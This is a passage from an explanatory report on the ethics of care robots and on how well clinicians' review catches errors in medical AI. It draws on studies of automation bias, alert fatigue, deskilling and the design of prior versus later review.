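The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has rejected a treatment. Anderson and Anderson think machines are less likely to take on this task because it is so ethically sensitive, and that giving reminders suits them better. They also hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. This principle is cautious, but it makes the robot's authority depend on agreement among ethicists and gives the patient no say.

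In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (Misselhorn, 2019), the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn objects that it is unclear what makes someone an expert in ethics, and argues that the people affected should say which values matter to them. She adds that the three duties leave out dignity, bodily integrity and privacy, and that the rule is the same for everyone. One person may welcome a robot that intervenes whenever he stops moving, while another may find it infuriating.

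Misselhorn proposes that the robot start with a training phase, in which it shows the user scenarios and builds a profile of his values from his choices. It would keep adjusting the profile as he commented on its decisions. For example, if the man with Parkinson's disease cared a great deal about being left alone, the robot might raise the threshold for harm from 1 to 1.5 and call the nurse at 1 p.m. instead of noon.

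This respects differences between people better than a single rule. But a patient may not know how an extra hour without the drug will affect him, so a clinician would have to explain the risk before the robot adopted his preference. Misselhorn also recognises that some old people ask for little because they have come to believe they don't deserve care. She suggests discussing such views in interviews and focus groups instead of just recording them. A robot that learned only from the user's choices could reinforce these views.

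### What critical care nurses would allow

Nurses would have to work beside these machines and might take the blame for their mistakes. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) describes seven focus groups held over Zoom with 38 intensive care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals. The nurses discussed five invented situations, including a robot that helped a patient move and an AI recommendation that was persuasive but misleading.

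They welcomed help with documents, transport and heavy physical work, as long as a nurse could tell the machine when to start and stop. They objected to robots that acted unsupervised in three situations:

- **Giving medicines.** One nurse said that robots should not do this at all for now, but might later under supervision.
- **Being alone with a patient.** Another would not let a robot into the room without a nurse, because it could frighten the patient.
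- **Caring for children.** A third said that even the smallest mistake could kill a child.

Many of the nurses linked their wish for control to the risk of being blamed. One said that if a nurse follows the machine's advice and the patient is harmed, the nurse is at fault. This fear is reasonable, and some of the nurses' caution might ease if hospitals or manufacturers accepted liability for the machines.

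The nurses counted calculating doses among the routine support tasks that a machine could take over, but they did not want it to give the drug. A wrong calculation can do as much harm as a wrong injection, as in the case of the boy who swallowed 38½ tablets. The nurses may have treated the two tasks differently because a nurse can check a calculation before acting on it.

The nurses' concerns were based more on expectation than experience. About 92% had never or only rarely used AI for problems in intensive care, and most had little or no routine experience of robots. Their average age was 28, and only six worked in paediatric intensive care. The study is good evidence of what worried this group, but it cannot show whether a supervised robot would give medicines less safely than a tired nurse.

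### Advice from a robot in a pharmacy

A customer may judge a robot differently when the alternative is an embarrassing conversation with a person. In *Do you wanna dance?*, Hägglund, Andtfolk and colleagues (2024) asked six Finnish women aged 29 to 37 to act out buying emergency contraception in a mock pharmacy. Finnish pharmacies sell these pills without a prescription but must give advice with them. A Furhat robot, which has a talking, projected face, gave the advice without a pharmacist taking part.

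The robot asked how many hours had passed since unprotected sex, and about allergies, illnesses and regular medicines. It then presented the suitable pills, using fixed rules the researchers had worked out with pharmacists, and the customer chose. All six women had acted out the same purchase with a human pharmacist about two months earlier, so they could compare the robot with the pharmacist.

Some customers preferred the robot because they felt no shame in front of it. Others did not trust its advice and would have checked it with a pharmacist. One suggested a button to call staff, and most saw a benefit in having a human involved. Privacy was also a problem, because the robot spoke loudly enough for other customers to hear.

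Embarrassment can affect safety as well as comfort, because a woman who feels judged may not mention a medicine she takes that makes the contraceptive pill less effective. A robot might get a more honest answer, but one participant thought people might lie to it just to get to the next question. In another conversation, the robot moved on without registering what the customer had told it about her allergies. A pharmacist can make the same mistake, but is more likely to notice the customer's surprise and go back.

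The study suggests that pharmacies should let customers choose between a robot and a person. Some women thought the robot could work like a self-service checkout for a familiar medicine, but they wanted a pharmacist for anything complicated. However, a customer does not always know that her case is complicated. The study cannot show how often the robot's advice would be right, because it had only six participants, who were playing a role and did not need the pills.

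### Touch, privacy and refusal

A patient may consent to a treatment but still object to how she is washed, lifted or watched. For example, she may agree to move from her bed to a chair but not want a machine to put its arms under her. Several of the Istanbul nurses felt the same when they imagined themselves as patients, and one wanted nurses to handle all physical contact.

The Prindle Institute, which publishes essays on ethics, argues that patients have no reason to feel humiliated in front of a robot, because it cannot look at a naked body with disgust or amusement. Someone who needs help using the toilet every day might well prefer a machine to a stranger. But people can feel humiliated by their situation even when nobody is watching, so being handled like an object by a robot may still be degrading. The patient's preference is a better guide than a general rule for or against robots.

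Refusal is also harder to act on once a robot has started to move a patient. If a patient says "stop" while Yurina is holding her above the bed, the robot has to keep her steady and lower her before it can switch off, which means continuing to touch her after she has withdrawn her consent. A human caregiver would have to do the same, but could explain and reassure her. Staff therefore need to ask before each lift and should not treat earlier agreement as permission.

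In home care, a robot often intrudes mainly by monitoring its user. A robot that reports missed medicines has to collect information about what its user does all day. *Care Monitoring and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015), which draws on research with older people and their carers, uses such monitoring as an example of how a robot can create tension between them. A daughter may want to know every time her father misses a tablet, while he may be willing to tell the nurse but not her. Johnston (2022) asks how to protect the data when a robot records an older person's movements at home.

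In 2022 the security company Cynerio reported software flaws in TUG delivery carts that would have let an attacker drive the carts and watch through their cameras. Even patients who had never touched the robot could have been filmed. The maker fixed the flaws.

Refusals are hardest to interpret when the patient's memory is failing. Anderson and Anderson's reminder robot is designed for competent adults, but nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, according to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*. Many of them can still make their own decisions about treatment. Suppose a woman with this condition tells the robot she has already taken her tablet, but the packet is still in the dispenser. She may have forgotten, she may have taken one from an old bottle, or she may be politely refusing. Handing her the packet would be right in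 the first case, could cause an overdose in the second and would ignore her wishes in the third. To find out what happened, a nurse or relative would have to talk to her and perhaps look for the old bottle.

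## Whether clinicians' review catches machine errors

Prior review, supervised execution and later review all depend on a clinician noticing when the machine is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly by planting errors in a machine's output and seeing how many clinicians accept them.

### Two forms of automation bias

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a doctor might read that a patient has black stools, a possible sign of bleeding, but still approve the blood thinner the software recommends. In an *error of omission*, a clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a doctor never asks about bleeding because the software did not flag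 it.

Dratsch and colleagues tested the first kind on 27 radiologists, in an experiment that Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?* The radiologists graded 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

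| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms. But no patient depended on the result, and real products make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but not how often this happens in a clinic. Experience may protect them better against real software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, with and without a commercial program.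 The program's false alarms swayed inexperienced readers but did not sway very experienced ones.

In an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, according to Sánchez. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, an omission is harder to check than a misplaced mark because nothing shows the reader where to look.

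Machine errors are particularly hard for clinicians to catch when software recommends treatment. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 24 AI systems on cases based on family doctors' requests for specialist advice. More than 80% of the potentially severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an important test. To catch an omission, a reviewer has to think of the missing item without a prompt.

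### Doctors who receive flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

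About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if it made no difference on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice the overall difference. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, but it did not fully protect them.

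This weakness may not be specific to advice from machines. In another experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to AI or to a human expert.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing review itself, because it recorded doctors' answers before they saw the AI's. Forty-six doctors who treat skin conditions each answered 16 questions, then saw the AI's answers with passages from its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

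In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). Doctors did so in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one passage seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the quality of the passages. Still, the result raises a concern about the FDA's fourth criterion, under which software should let professionals review the basis for each recommendation, because a passage about the right disease can make a wrong answer look well founded.

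Doctors may also lack the knowledge to spot an error. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians decided how to treat difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without AI advice, they chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time. A physician who would have made the same mistake as the machine is unlikely to catch it, although recognising a bad suggestion can be easier than thinking of a good one.

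### Why prescribers dismiss safety alerts

With drug-safety alerts, the software checks the prescriber rather than the other way around. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact, the ordering system displays a warning, which the doctor can accept or override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the available studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of interaction alerts.

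Many overrides are reasonable. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that reviewers judged 63–100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, depending on the study. For drug interaction alerts, the range was 0–95%, which is too wide to support many conclusions about prescribers in general.

A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in a year. The two most common reasons, which together accounted for 60% of the overrides, were that the physician would monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended". But these reasons are quick to select from a menu, so they do not prove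 that anyone monitored the patient.

Overriding alerts can become a habit. After enough false alarms, clinicians may dismiss a true one without reading it, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains. In the case of the boy who swallowed 38½ tablets, both the doctor and the pharmacist had clicked past an overdose warning.

Alert fatigue makes people reject too much and automation bias makes them accept too much, but both can develop from experience. After 49 pointless alerts, a prescriber expects the next one to be pointless too, just as a reviewer who has approved 49 sound renewals expects the next one to be sound. A check can still be worth having when people usually dismiss it. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* reports that ordering systems with drug alerts reduce medication errors overall despite high override rates.

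### Do clinicians lose the skills that review requires?

A reviewer has to be able to do the task without the machine, and so does a surgeon who takes over from a robot. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published evidence that this ability can decline. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres who had started using AI during colonoscopy to mark possible growths on the video from inside the bowel. The endoscopists still did some examinations without AI, and the researchers compared those with examinations from before they started using it.

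In the three months before they began using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI.

This was an observational study of two short periods, so the AI may not have caused the decline. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else at the centres may have changed. Sánchez found no other study that directly measured such a loss of skill and treats this one as an early signal.

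A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among endoscopists after researchers took their AI away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. The six experienced endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three got better and three got worse. Inexperienced endoscopists found more while they used the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill.

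Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That is reassuring for a doctor who moves to a hospital without AI, but less so for one who checks a machine's work every day and, like the Polish endoscopists, keeps working with it.

The effect on trainees may differ. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had learned with AI did better in later examinations than those who had learned without it, but the study included only six endoscopists.

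### When the pair does better, and when the machine does better alone

Large trials in which clinicians used AI to find abnormalities on images have mostly had good results. In the Swedish mammography trial MASAI, which included about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual practice of two radiologists reading each mammogram. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it, according to Sánchez.

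AI can also help by checking clinicians' work. At primary care clinics in Nairobi, a program called AI Consult pointed out possible mistakes while clinicians were seeing patients. Physicians who graded the records for *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found that clinicians with the program made 12.7% fewer treatment errors. However, two physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the number of errors found depends partly on who reviews the records.

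In diagnosis from written cases, AI alone has often done better than physicians using it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use ordinary references with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4, barely above the 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.4, and 101 physicians. Physicians with AI wrote better treatment plans than those without it, but still scored below the best AI systems alone. They often left out good recommendations from the AI. If they had added everything it suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the AI's, because the two made different mistakes.

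*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of studies. On average, though, people with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, especially in decision-making tasks.

Sánchez suggests that whether review catches errors depends on how hard the output is to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, reviewing a prescription will usually be harder than reviewing a mark on a mammogram.

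These results do not show that reviewing a good machine's decisions before they take effect makes them worse. The physicians in both diagnostic trials wrote their own answers with AI's help, which gave them many chances to depart from good advice. A reviewer who can only approve a finished decision or send it back has fewer such chances. The trials also used written cases, so they could not test whether a clinician would have noticed information the AI was never given.

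### A thousand decisions with 20 errors

Suppose software makes 1,000 prescribing decisions and 20 are wrong. If clinicians check every decision before it takes effect, they will check all 20 wrong ones, but if they check a random 10% afterward, they will check two of the wrong ones on average.

| | Reviewer catches 50% of errors | Reviewer catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review: errors stopped | 10 | 18 |
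| Prior review: errors that reach patients | 10 | 2 |
| Later review: errors that reach patients | 20 | 20 |
| Later review: errors found afterwards | 1 | 1.8 |
| Later review: errors nobody finds | 19 | 18.2 |

With prior review, a reviewer who catches 50% of errors lets five times as many reach patients as one who catches 90%. The reviewer's skill hardly changes the number of errors that go unfound when only 10% of decisions are sampled, because the reviewer never sees most of them.

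Sampling can still improve the software. If each decision has a one-in-ten chance of being reviewed, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 errors is 64% with the weaker reviewer (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 85% with the better one (1 − 0.91²⁰). Fixing the cause of that error could prevent the next 20 if all 20 have the same cause, but would leave 19 other causes in place if each error has its own.

A reviewer who misses errors also makes the software look more accurate than it is. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches half the errors will report an error rate of about 1%. A high agreement rate, like the one in Utah's refill trial, could come from good software or from inattentive reviewers.

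A 90% catch rate looks optimistic for a reviewer who has only the same information as the software. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors resisted the AI's wrong answer 65% of the time, but this counts only cases in which they already had the right answer. Their catch rate for all of the AI's errors was therefore probably lower. However, those errors were on difficult exam questions, and a reviewer might easily spot a grossly excessive dose.

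The error rate in this example, one in 50 decisions, is also much lower than in most of the experiments. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when the software is good.

### What makes review effective

Reviewers need enough time to catch errors. Reviewing 1,000 decisions takes five hours at 18 seconds each and 50 hours at three minutes each. If 20 of those decisions are wrong, and the slower review catches 90% of the errors while the faster one catches 50%, the extra 45 hours would stop eight more errors. That much time is hard to justify for acne cream but may be worthwhile for blood thinners. Wu and colleagues argue that checking every output will become unsustainable as AI produces more recommendations.

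More time helps little if the reviewer has only the software's own summary, as the apixaban renewal showed. The reviewer's own opinion also counts as independent information. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combining diagnoses that people and AI had made separately gave better results than either alone.

It is less clear that the clinician has to decide first. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of 70 clinicians, tested an AI that compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and listed where they disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when the AI gave its opinion first. The order made no significant difference, and listing the disagreements may have mattered more. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than either group that used it.

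Other AI models can direct clinicians' attention to doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. But other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes that all the models tend to make, and a false green light could make a reviewer less careful.

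Reviewers also need the power to refuse. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a written explanation and a phone call, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve. Reviewers also have a reason to approve if their employer counts refusals against them or the software company can overrule them. A clinician who cannot realistically refuse serves mainly to take the blame for the machine's errors, a role known as a "moral crumple zone".

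An organisation can measure its reviewers by mixing in decisions that it knows to be wrong and removing them before they reach a patient. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Suppose a clinic plants 30 errors and its reviewers catch 15. Their catch rate is about 50%, so if they also found ten real errors, there were probably about 20:

10 / 0.5 = 20

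With only 30 planted errors, the catch rate could be from about 31% to 69%, so there could be roughly 15 to 32 real errors. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch every tenfold overdose may still miss a drug that no longer suits the patient.

Planted errors also give reviewers feedback, if somebody promptly tells them what they missed. Without that feedback, a reviewer may approve a harmful renewal and never learn that the patient was hospitalized, because another doctor treated her there. Following up patients would tell reviewers about such harm, but researchers seldom do it, even for alerts. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes.

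### Which kind of review suits which task

Prior review suits decisions that can wait and could do serious harm before anyone notices, such as starting a blood thinner. It is worth doing only if the reviewer has information the software lacks.

Supervised execution suits physical tasks in which the clinician can see a fault develop and has time to stop it, such as milling bone while a surgeon watches. It would not suit prescribing by software, because a wrong prescription looks the same on the screen as a right one.

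Later review suits frequent decisions whose errors do little harm or are easy to reverse. It can also reveal faults that even a careful doctor couldn't see by looking at one case at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez.

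A clinic can combine these methods according to risk. Suppose that 100 of its 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners and its staff can carefully review 150 renewals. A random sample of 150 would include only about 15 of the blood thinner renewals, and staff would check those only after patients had received the drugs. The clinic could instead review all 100 before they go out and a sample of 50 from the other 900 afterwards.
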